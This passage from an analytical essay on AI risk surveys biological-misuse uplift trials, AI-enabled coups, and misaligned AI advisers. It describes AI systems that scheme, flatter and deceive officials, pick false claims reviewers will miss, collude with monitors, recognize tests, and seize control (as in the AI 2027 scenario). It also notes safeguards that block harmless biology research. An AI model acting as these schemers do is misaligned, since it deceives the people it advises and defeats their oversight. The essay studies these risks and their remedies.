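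Lack of skill has probably prevented some biological attacks. In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons but is not known to have killed anyone with them. The worry is that a chatbot could supply the missing expertise.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this in a real laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus. The virus they used was harmless. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and nobody taught either group the techniques.

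Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant when the analysis included everyone. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

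So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

AI helps much more with work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

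*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with an earlier OpenAI model, points out that describing an attack is much easier than carrying one out. Laboratory work takes manual skill, and both groups in the larger trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot. The models also made mistakes that novices could not catch. People with AI requested their first materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. A would-be attacker who trusts a chatbot too readily therefore has the same problem as a trusting official, but the attacker's mistakes make the attack more likely to fail.

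This protection may not last. The models in the trial are more than a year old, and people are getting better at using them. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain anything in secret, as a real attacker would have to do.

### What developers concluded

Anthropic assesses whether each new Claude model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and whether it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, concluded that these models could do the first but not the second, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusions. OpenAI was more tentative in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in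 biology as a precaution but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm.

Anthropic's first answer does not contradict the laboratory trial, because it concerns newer models and people who already have some training. Its second answer depends more on judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams worked on hard research problems with Mythos 5.2, the latest model. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of the 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was.

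Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably still below the second threshold. But he objects that Anthropic has not said clearly what result would have put the model above it, and he doubts that this kind of test will reveal a dangerous model in advance. The complaint is reasonable, because the numbers rise with each model and someone at Anthropic has to decide when they are high enough.

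### Who gets the strongest model

On the misuse account, the danger depends on who has access to AI, what they want, and how much it adds to their abilities. Suppose 200 people try to carry out a biological attack over ten years, each with a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.2. If AI makes each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the expected number rises to 0.28. If AI also encourages another 200 people to try, the expected number rises to 0.56. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a gap in the evidence, because laboratory trials measure how much AI helps people but not how many more it encourages to try.

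Each of the usual remedies acts on one of these factors. A model that refuses dangerous requests adds less to an attacker's abilities. Developers can limit access by screening users or restricting who gets a powerful model. The threat of punishment may discourage people who would otherwise try.

Anthropic combines several of these remedies by releasing one model in two versions, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use it. When Fable's safeguards block a question, an older and less capable Claude model answers instead, according to Deutscher's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (2026).

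Such safeguards also hinder harmless work. When Anthropic released the first pair of models in June, it acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable would sometimes block innocent requests, although the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. By August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 still blocks most questions about research biology, though some of that research could save lives. Deutscher writes that Mythos 5.2 accurately modelled 28 of 34 shells of harmless viruses, a type that some therapies use to deliver drugs.

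Screening is less effective against trusted insiders than against strangers. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who researched vaccines at an Army laboratory. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of person a verification programme would approve. Restricted release also fails once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then run a copy and remove its safeguards.

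### A leader who controls the AI

A leader who seizes power with AI may not need to get past any screening. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that taking over a country has always required many people to cooperate. Communist hardliners who tried to take control of the Soviet Union in August 1991 failed within three days, partly because special forces officers refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, fewer people would have the chance to refuse.

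People could use AI to seize power in several ways. A head of state might have AI systems built to obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. A company's leaders could train a hidden loyalty to themselves into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to an AI that is far better than any other at planning, persuasion or hacking.

The misuse account fits this case well, since someone with a harmful aim uses AI to achieve it. The standard remedies for misuse are less suited to it, because the leader may control the agency that does the screening, and if the coup succeeds he will control the courts too. Refusals could still work if AI systems refused to help with a coup no matter who asked, and if outside experts could check the systems for hidden loyalties.

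Restricted release might make a coup easier, because the fewer people who have the strongest model, the greater their advantage over everyone else. A government could keep such a model from most of the public to guard against biological attacks, and still guard against coups by giving screened access to several independent groups, such as parliament, the courts and competing agencies. But this wouldn't limit what the developer's own leaders can do, and Anthropic's verification programmes, which screen outside organizations, were not designed for that.

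### The official who passes every check

The southern prime minister in the invented border crisis would pass all the checks. She ordered a strike because of an honest mistake in an AI assessment.

| Remedy | Biological attacker | Leader planning a coup | Official who trusts a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Block many dangerous requests | Work only if the AI refuses its owner too | No effect, because her questions are permitted |
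| Screening | Stops strangers but can miss a trusted expert | Little effect if he controls it | She is authorized |
| Restricted release | Keeps the strongest model from most attackers | Could increase his advantage | She is one of the people with access |
| Punishment | Deters some | Works only if the coup fails | Little to deter, because she means well |

The analyst in the Chinese ship episode would have passed them too, since asking what a ship is carrying is normal intelligence work. A filter on requests cannot detect carelessness, because careless and careful people can type the same question.

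Measures against misuse could occasionally leave an official worse informed. If someone at a health ministry asks Fable about a new disease in an emergency, the safeguards might send her question to the weaker model, and she might act on a worse answer. Her ministry could avoid this by applying for Mythos in advance. Users who were screened for access to the strongest model may also trust its answers more.

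A different kind of refusal might help, in which an AI military adviser declines to estimate the chance of an attack unless it can cite the reports behind the estimate. In the border crisis, this would have shown that the system was relying on images of the launchers and some intercepted messages, with no information from the foreign ministry. A prime minister in a hurry might switch to a system without this rule, so the rule would have to apply to every system her government used.

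### Catastrophe without an AI that wants anything

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the existential danger from AI comes from systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from controlling people and resources. One reply is that the AI needs only the first, because a person can supply the planning and the understanding. For example, an intelligence agency could use a system that excelled at hacking and manipulation but had no aims, and the agency could decide when to attack and when to hide. People also planned the Stuxnet operation, in which malware with no aims damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges.

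If that is right, making sure that AI systems do what their users intend would not prevent every catastrophe, since a malicious user could intend one. This part of the argument seems sound, but the further claim that such a catastrophe may arrive years before AI can plan for itself now seems weaker. Deutscher reports that when an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build an operating system, it ran 1,000 AI agents and finished in about eight days. A dictator with a system like that would have less planning to do. He could also run more operations at once, since his own attention would limit him less.

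According to the reply, institutional failure could also lead to catastrophe without malice. The AI would not need to be very capable, since the southern army already had missiles and the AI contributed only a false report. A more capable model might prevent the prime minister's mistake, but it would make a terrorist more dangerous unless the safeguards held.

### A ruler with bad aims and bad advice

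Some cases combine deliberate misuse with misplaced trust in AI. Suppose a ruler wants to annex a neighbouring country, but will invade only if he has at least an even chance of winning. His AI adviser tells him the chance is 70%. The evidence supported an estimate of only 20%, but the adviser relied on his army's reports, which exaggerated how ready the troops were. He invades, the war goes badly, and hundreds of thousands of people die.

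Rulers have received advice like this from people. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, the White House said it had information that Vladimir Putin felt misled by his military. The hypothetical ruler may well not have heard the truth without AI either, because his generals wrote the reports and might have given him the same 70% in person.

If they would have told him the truth, then the war would not have happened without both his aims and the AI's error. A peaceful ruler would have had no use for the estimate, and this ruler would not have invaded if he had known the odds. He ordered the invasion to serve his own goal, although the outcome served nobody's. Neither "misuse" nor "accident" fully describes the war, because the first omits the AI's error and the second omits the ruler's plan to take another country.

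The choice of label matters because the usual remedy for an accident, a more accurate adviser, also helps an aggressor choose his wars. Suppose ten such rulers are each considering an invasion. Three have a good chance of winning and would invade if their advisers' estimates were correct. Over-optimistic advisers persuade another three. Making the advisers accurate would prevent three of the six wars, leaving the three that the aggressors were most likely to win. Advisers that refused to help plan any invasion might prevent more, but an aggressor could still ask how strong his neighbours are. He would probably get an answer, because every defence ministry has legitimate reasons to ask that question.

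A ruler who has used AI to take power may be especially easy to mislead. He turned to AI because officers and officials might have refused his orders, and in replacing them he removed people who could have told him that the AI was wrong. He depends on it to learn whether his remaining troops are loyal and what his rivals are planning. If the AI had a goal of its own, he would be the only person it had to deceive to pursue it.

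## An AI that misleads the people it advises

A dictator who has driven out everyone honest is easy to deceive, but an elected government could also hand power to a misaligned AI adviser, one approval at a time. The adviser might not need to escape or attack, as machines do in many stories about loss of control, because officials who find its advice useful may give it what it needs.

### How officials come to rely on the adviser in *AI 2027*

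*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, gives the most detailed account of this. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds a series of increasingly capable AI systems, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, while a Chinese rival follows a few months behind. The story has two endings, and people lose control in the one where the race continues.

The reliance starts inside OpenBrain, where managers begin asking Agent-3 in June 2027 how to divide up resources and handle the government. They are sceptical at first, but its short-term advice keeps turning out well. Its successor, Agent-4, is misaligned, because OpenBrain mostly rewarded success at tasks during training and could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases. That autumn, safety researchers find several signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo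 to the press. The government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 because the evidence is circumstantial and China is only two months behind.

Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. By December, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5, and most people with access talk to it for hours a day. It explains complicated issues better than their staff do. It also plays down arguments for anything against its interests.

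In 2028 the American AI convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and offers to design weapons that can resist them. The commanders set aside their unease about taking people out of the loop. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. After a huge arms build-up on both sides, the two AIs propose a peace deal in which a joint successor replaces them, and the governments accept. The successor has its predecessors' goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

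Until then, people approved nearly every important step and could have refused. The commanders' decision in 2028 resembles the prime minister's in the version of the border crisis where the AI deceived her. But she had only one report and one night, and the commanders had better reason to believe their source because it had given them excellent advice for months.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, so it does not assume that an AI can talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 also gives better advice than anyone else, so an official who refused to use it would be at a disadvantage against colleagues who did.

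A story with this many steps is unlikely to come true in detail. One changed vote would have tied the committee, and in the other ending OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. The scenario is more useful for showing which decisions would matter than for estimating how likely the outcome is.

### Christiano's warning, in 2019 and now

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, described a similar danger years earlier. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from the difference between what is easy to measure and what people care about. Reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and a system that learns by trial and error may learn to do it by discouraging complaints. Persuading someone is likewise easier to measure than helping them find out what is true.

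Christiano expects that as AI gets better at whatever it can measure, reports will look better while the things they describe get worse. Investors who want to improve the world could end up with advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have done so. For a while people would notice such problems and fix them, but eventually the systems would be too complicated for anyone to follow. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong. The scenario in this part of the essay doesn't require any AI to have a plan. It resembles gradual disempowerment, except that misleading reports play a larger part.

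The second part of the essay is about systems that seek influence. Training might not remove such a system, because it would perform well as a way to gain influence. At first it would make itself useful, for example by giving reasonable-looking policy advice so that more people would consult it. The danger would come during a war or another shock, when many such systems might stop cooperating at once, leaving people unable to recover. Or leaders might find, without any visible disaster, that their institutions no longer obeyed them.

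Christiano was describing many systems spread across an economy, whereas *AI 2027* follows one company's AI over a few years. But he wrote in 2019 that if progress were fast enough, the same problems would arise inside an AI lab instead of across the world, and he now expects fast progress. In a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, quoted at length in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By this he meant that AI systems would be pursuing goals of their own and nobody, including the US president, could stop them. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. Days later, in an interview published as Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

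These figures are one expert's judgement. He recently joined the board that oversees OpenAI, though he told Patel he was speaking for himself. The mechanism has changed less than the timing. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the lectures repeated the complaint that training rewards a high score instead of real help.

In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports that Christiano also described how human disagreements could help a misaligned AI. The AI could recruit human allies or set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI was the problem or the government was abusing its power.

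### Three advisers and three reviewers

Bad advice can come from three kinds of system. An erratic adviser makes mistakes at random. A flattering adviser has learned to give answers that people like, so its mistakes tend to agree with what the reader already believes. A scheming adviser has a goal of its own and misleads people when that would serve the goal. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 is mostly a flattering adviser and Agent-4 is a scheming one. Agent-3 is honest where its trainers could check its answers and agreeable elsewhere.

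Suppose three people review every report before it reaches a leader, and each catches 80% of the errors. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if all three rely on the same flawed source, they may miss the same errors, and up to 20% will get through. That is roughly what happened at Minab, where everyone who relied on the target database had the same wrong label for the school.

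A flattering adviser can do as much damage even when the three reviewers are independent. If its errors fit what the reviewers already think, each might catch only 40% of them. The chance that all three miss a given error is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

Suppose an AI adviser could choose among 1,000 false claims, only eight of which would get past all three reviewers. An erratic adviser would make one of those eight only by luck, while a scheming adviser that understood the reviewers perfectly would always choose one of them. If the schemer could identify one only half the time and otherwise picked at random, about half of its false claims would still reach the leader.

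| Where the errors come from | Share that all three reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| Erratic adviser, independent reviewers | 0.8% |
| Erratic adviser, reviewers share a flawed source | Up to 20% |
| Flattering adviser, reviewers share the leader's beliefs | 21.6% |
| Scheming adviser that guesses right half the time | About 50% |
| Scheming adviser that understands the reviewers perfectly | 100% |

All these percentages depend on invented figures for how many errors each reviewer catches, or for how well the schemer can predict what reviewers will miss. A schemer might also make far fewer false claims than an erratic adviser, so fewer errors could get through overall, but the ones that did would serve its goal.

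The difference also affects how much trust a good record justifies. Suppose a ministry initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its adviser is erratic and makes a serious error in 1% of its advice. The ministry then checks 500 pieces of advice and finds nothing wrong. An erratic adviser would have a less than 1% chance of passing all 500 checks (0.99⁵⁰⁰), so the ministry's suspicion should fall from 10% to under 0.1%.

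Suppose instead that the ministry had thought there was a 10% chance the adviser was a schemer and a 90% chance it was sound. A schemer has good reason to earn trust by giving honest advice on routine questions, so it might have a 95% chance of a clean record. A clean record on the same 500 checks, which would nearly rule out carelessness, should then lower the ministry's suspicion of scheming only from 10% to about 9.5%.

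A good track record is weak evidence of honesty in this example, because the example assumes a competent schemer. One reason for hope, according to Christiano, is that training changes systems gradually, so influence-seeking might first appear in a form too clumsy to succeed. A clean record would be stronger evidence if the adviser had had a real opportunity to gain something by lying in some of the checks. Developers try to create such opportunities in tests, but Christiano warned in Toronto that AI systems can recognize a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

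A flattering adviser falls between the two. It will have a good record on questions where people can check the answers, but that record is weak evidence of how it behaves on questions nobody can check, such as whether a rival government is bluffing.

### Whether AI can change people's minds

A misaligned adviser would still have to influence its users. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a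 chat about an unrelated topic, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

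Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of false claims barely affected whether people felt their partner had lied. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* describes three earlier experiments, with almost 77,000 people, in which arguments with more facts and evidence were more persuasive but tended to be less accurate. So an official who feels better informed after a long session with an AI adviser can't take that feeling as a sign that the adviser told her the truth.

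Five to ten months later, the average shift from talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would protect a country from a slow campaign to change its opinions better than it would protect a leader who has to decide the same night.

People also have to discuss a subject with an AI before it can change their minds about it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change people's minds moved it by 21 points.

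The gap exists partly because the covert chatbot seldom had an opening. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered it. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even among those who did encounter the argument, the effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained case. People also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it.

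An official's situation combines features of both experiments. She asks her adviser directly about the missile launchers, so it doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up, and its answer may run to several pages. But she takes the answer as analysis and has less reason to be on guard than someone in an open debate. On the other hand, her staff may disagree, and a claim about launchers is easier to check than an opinion about basic income. Neither experiment tested an adviser that people had relied on for a year, or one that was usually right.

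The evidence suggests that AI can influence someone who consults it about a decision, but that a chatbot would struggle to change a whole population's views in secret. *AI 2027* depends mostly on the first, since Agent-5 gains power by advising a fairly small number of officials.

### How close present systems are

In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

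METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that the methods behind the report would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic showed METR but left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A risk that is low because models have limited capabilities will not stay low if those capabilities keep improving, and Anthropic has released a stronger model since July. Limited capabilities also protect less against misleading advice than against a takeover, because a takeover requires an AI to succeed at many things over a long time, while a single slanted answer could mislead a general who already has missiles.

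### What it would take to cause extinction

*AI 2027* ends with the death of almost everyone, which is much harder to bring about than a war. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025 by the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined three ways AI might try to kill every human being: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule out extinction but concluded that it would be immensely difficult to cause, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. Even a very deadly disease, for example, would probably leave isolated survivors.

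According to the RAND study, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would need the objective of doing so, and control over physical systems that could do it, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade or deceive people into helping while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it were dead.

An erratic adviser could start a war that killed hundreds of millions of people, but it has no objective, so it would not then try to kill the survivors. If the RAND analysis is right, honest mistakes are unlikely to cause extinction, and a scheming adviser is more dangerous partly because it would continue after the first disaster. Agent-5 and its successor meet all four conditions, and they get most of the weapons and factories they need from governments that believe they are defending themselves.

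In the takeover Christiano describes, many people might survive but lose any say over their future. If that loss were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe even without extinction. An AI whose only goal was to stay in charge would not need to kill everyone, and it might not need to maintain itself either if people were still alive to run the power stations. The RAND study is therefore more reassuring about extinction than about loss of control.

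### What to do about an adviser that may be lying

People who take this account seriously want research that can reveal a model's goals from its internal workings, since its answers may not reveal them. Many also want to slow AI development. Christiano told his audience that developers should stop training bigger and smarter models now, until they have the means to slow down safely later. Someone who worried only about honest errors would not make either measure a high priority. The usual remedy for honest errors is to make the adviser more accurate, but that could make a scheming AI more dangerous, because officials would trust it with more.

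Audits are another possibility. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could detect it by repeatedly asking the chatbot the same questions and looking for changes in its answers. This would work better for a public chatbot than for an adviser inside a defence ministry, where the answers are secret and the same question may never come up twice.

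A ministry could check its adviser by tracing one claim in ten back to the original evidence, chosen at random so that the adviser cannot know which. If a scheme required 30 false claims, and tracing a false claim always exposed it, the chance that all 30 would go undetected is about 4% (0.9³⁰). But a single false claim about missile launchers would go undetected nine times out of ten. For decisions that could depend on a single claim, the ministry would have to trace every claim that mattered.

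Random checks and a second source that does not depend on the adviser would catch honest errors as well as deception. A call to the foreign ministry would have helped the prime minister whether the AI had misread the launchers or lied about them. These safeguards are the most useful thing the two accounts have in common, because a government can adopt them before researchers settle how likely misalignment is.

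The second source has to be more independent if the adviser might be scheming. A different AI model may be enough to catch honest mistakes, provided it doesn't make the same ones. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses older models to monitor Agent-5, but one of them is Agent-4, which is on Agent-5's side. The Chinese AI understands what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it. A person who has seen the original evidence, or a telephone line to the other government, would be harder to compromise.

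When a check finds a false report, the right response depends on which of the two accounts is correct. If the cause was an honest error, engineers can correct it and the ministry can keep using the system. If the adviser was lying, its earlier advice is suspect too, and the ministry should stop using it until someone understands why it lied. Nobody may know at first which it was, and withdrawing the system could set the ministry back, especially if a rival is using a similar one. OpenBrain's oversight committee faced this choice about Agent-4 after the safety researchers had warned it.

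## How researchers and forecasters classify such a catastrophe

A government that discovers a false report may not know for months whether its adviser made a mistake or lied. Researchers who compile lists of AI risks still have to classify such cases, and they disagree about how. The easiest way to compare their lists is to use the simplest version of the border crisis, in which the system mistakes an exercise for an attack and the prime minister believes it.

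### Where the published lists put the prime minister

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and sorts them by who or what causes the harm. It attributes 42% to AI systems and 38% to people, and puts 21% under "other", which includes harm that arises from people and AI interacting (percentages are rounded). The prime minister's strike belongs under "other", because the false report would have done no damage if she had ignored it, and she would probably not have ordered the strike without it.

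"Other" also includes risks whose cause was ambiguous, so interaction accounts for less than 21%. The shares measure how often researchers describe each kind of cause, which may be only weakly related to how often it occurs. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators use training requirements for the risks people cause and technical standards for the risks AI causes, but they make no similar suggestion for the risks in between.

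Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks by type of harm, into 24 categories, and at least three fit her case. One is false information that an AI gives inadvertently and people act on. Another is over-reliance, which includes trusting AI in a critical situation. The third is loss of human agency, as in the finance ministry that could no longer write its own budget. They accept that the categories overlap, and they have not tested whether outsiders would sort a new case the same way.

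*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses only four headings: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It illustrates the AI race with a story that begins much like the border crisis. Officials give AI systems information about a rival's forces and ask for the best plan, and the systems plan better than people do. Both sides then fear a surprise attack and let their systems retaliate on their own, until one system responds to an attack that isn't happening.

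The prime minister kept the power to refuse, so the last step of that account did not happen in her case. If she hurried because the north had automated its command, the race still explains much of what she did. But the letter that nobody forwarded looks more like an organizational risk, the heading Hendrycks and colleagues use for accidents at institutions with a poor safety culture. They propose remedies such as international coordination for races, and audits and several layers of defence for organizations. Audits would not necessarily relieve the pressure of a race, because an army could pass every one and still leave its prime minister only a few minutes to decide.

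Google DeepMind's 2025 plan would classify the false report as a mistake and her fear of a faster rival as a structural risk. The International AI Safety Report 2026 divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classifies unreliable outputs as malfunctions, but excessive reliance on AI as a threat to human autonomy, a systemic risk.

| List | Most likely heading | Another that fits |
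|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | Other | AI, if the error seems decisive |
| Slattery and colleagues, by harm | False information | Over-reliance |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Organizational risks | AI race |
| Google DeepMind | Mistakes | Structural risks |
| International AI Safety Report | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |

These lists differ less than the number of headings suggests. They vary in whether they emphasize the faulty tool, the institution that failed to check it, or the pressure on the person using it, but none would classify her case as malicious use or as an AI pursuing its own goals.

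### How experts rank over-reliance

The choice of heading greatly affects how serious her mistake appears. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate the repository's 24 categories for 2025 to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Each expert rated severity only for risks in their own area.

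Over-reliance ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may care about something the severity scale doesn't measure, or that risks outside their own field may come to mind more easily. Loss of human agency was not in the top five of either ranking.

False information, however, ranked fifth by severity, 15 places above over-reliance, although both categories describe the prime minister's mistake. The experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as they were. A minister could therefore conclude that the problem was urgent or that it could wait, depending on which category they looked up.

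The gap is probably better evidence about what the experts had in mind than about cases like the prime minister's. Different groups rated the two categories, and none of the comments on over-reliance that Saeri and colleagues printed mentions a war. In one, an expert cites lawyers who used briefs containing AI fabrications in court. In another, which is closer to her problem, an expert warns that the models are so nearly accurate that people stop being suspicious of them.

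The experts gave every category, including the lowest-ranked, at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable. The border war, with several hundred thousand dead, falls short of the threshold for deaths but might meet the one for losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

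The experts also assigned responsibility for dealing with each risk. They gave most of it to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators, and much less to users, whom they considered among the most vulnerable. The prime minister uses the system and also leads the government that should regulate it, so her share of the responsibility depends on whether one counts her as a user or as part of the government.

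### The dispute over "accident"

Some researchers think the usual headings, accident and misuse, are harmful. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger argued in 2023 that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly because they would not suffer all of the harm themselves. He wrote that calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable, when the people involved should have known better, and that calling it misuse suggests a villain, although almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He objected mainly to treating the two words as the only choices.

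Suppose the southern generals knew the system gave false alarms but bought it anyway because the north had one. They would have meant no harm, but calling the catastrophe an accident might understate their responsibility.

Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's plan, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that excused people, because it suggests that no particular person or organization was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that "accident" leads people to ask only for more careful developers and to overlook the incentives that discourage care. In the Minab case, neither word would draw attention to the senior officials who reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence.

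Two other AI safety writers, Steven Byrnes and Rob Bensinger, defended the distinction between harm that an AI's developers intended and harm they did not. Byrnes found it useful because newcomers tend to assume that anyone who talks about AI killing everybody means that a person would use AI to do it. Bensinger admitted that the terms might not be ideal but called the concepts "very natural".

Bensinger also had a rule for mixed cases. If someone causes a disaster by trying to become a dictator using an AI he can't control, Bensinger would count it as an accident, because the man's aims don't matter if he has no way of achieving them. By the same reasoning, the ruler's invasion of his neighbour after his adviser put the chance of victory at 70% would also count as an accident. That seems wrong, since he would not have invaded if he had not wanted the territory. The rule works when an AI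 takes over, because the would-be dictator's aims soon stop mattering, but when an AI only gives advice, the aims of the person it advises still matter a great deal.

Byrnes eventually agreed that "accident" and "misuse" do not cover every case. He imagined a war that wipes out humanity while the AI on each side does what its generals want, and he would not call that an accident or misuse. Krueger answered that it would be odd to say the designers had intended that outcome, so the distinction was less clear than it seemed. The border crisis in which the AI's assessment was sound raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The prime minister wanted to protect her country, and hundreds of thousands of people died. Asking what the developers intended helps to separate an honest error from a planned war, but it helps little with a war that both sides started out of fear.

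Krueger's claim about the "large majority" is hard to reconcile with a paper he recommends, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. In it, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone treat structure as a way of looking at any risk. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the risk is structural, only how much a particular risk would fall if people's incentives changed.

Clarke and Whittlestone distinguish AI risks with structural causes from "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI. These two groups follow the two directions of pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. A nuclear war that began with a false AI report could go in either group, since AI made the error but nuclear weapons caused the deaths.

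A later commenter on the post, apparently Clarke, is more sceptical about sorting risks at all. The commenter attributes disasters to malice, incompetence or incentives, and often to a complicated mixture of the three. One could label each case by what mostly caused it, but it is unclear what "mostly" would mean.

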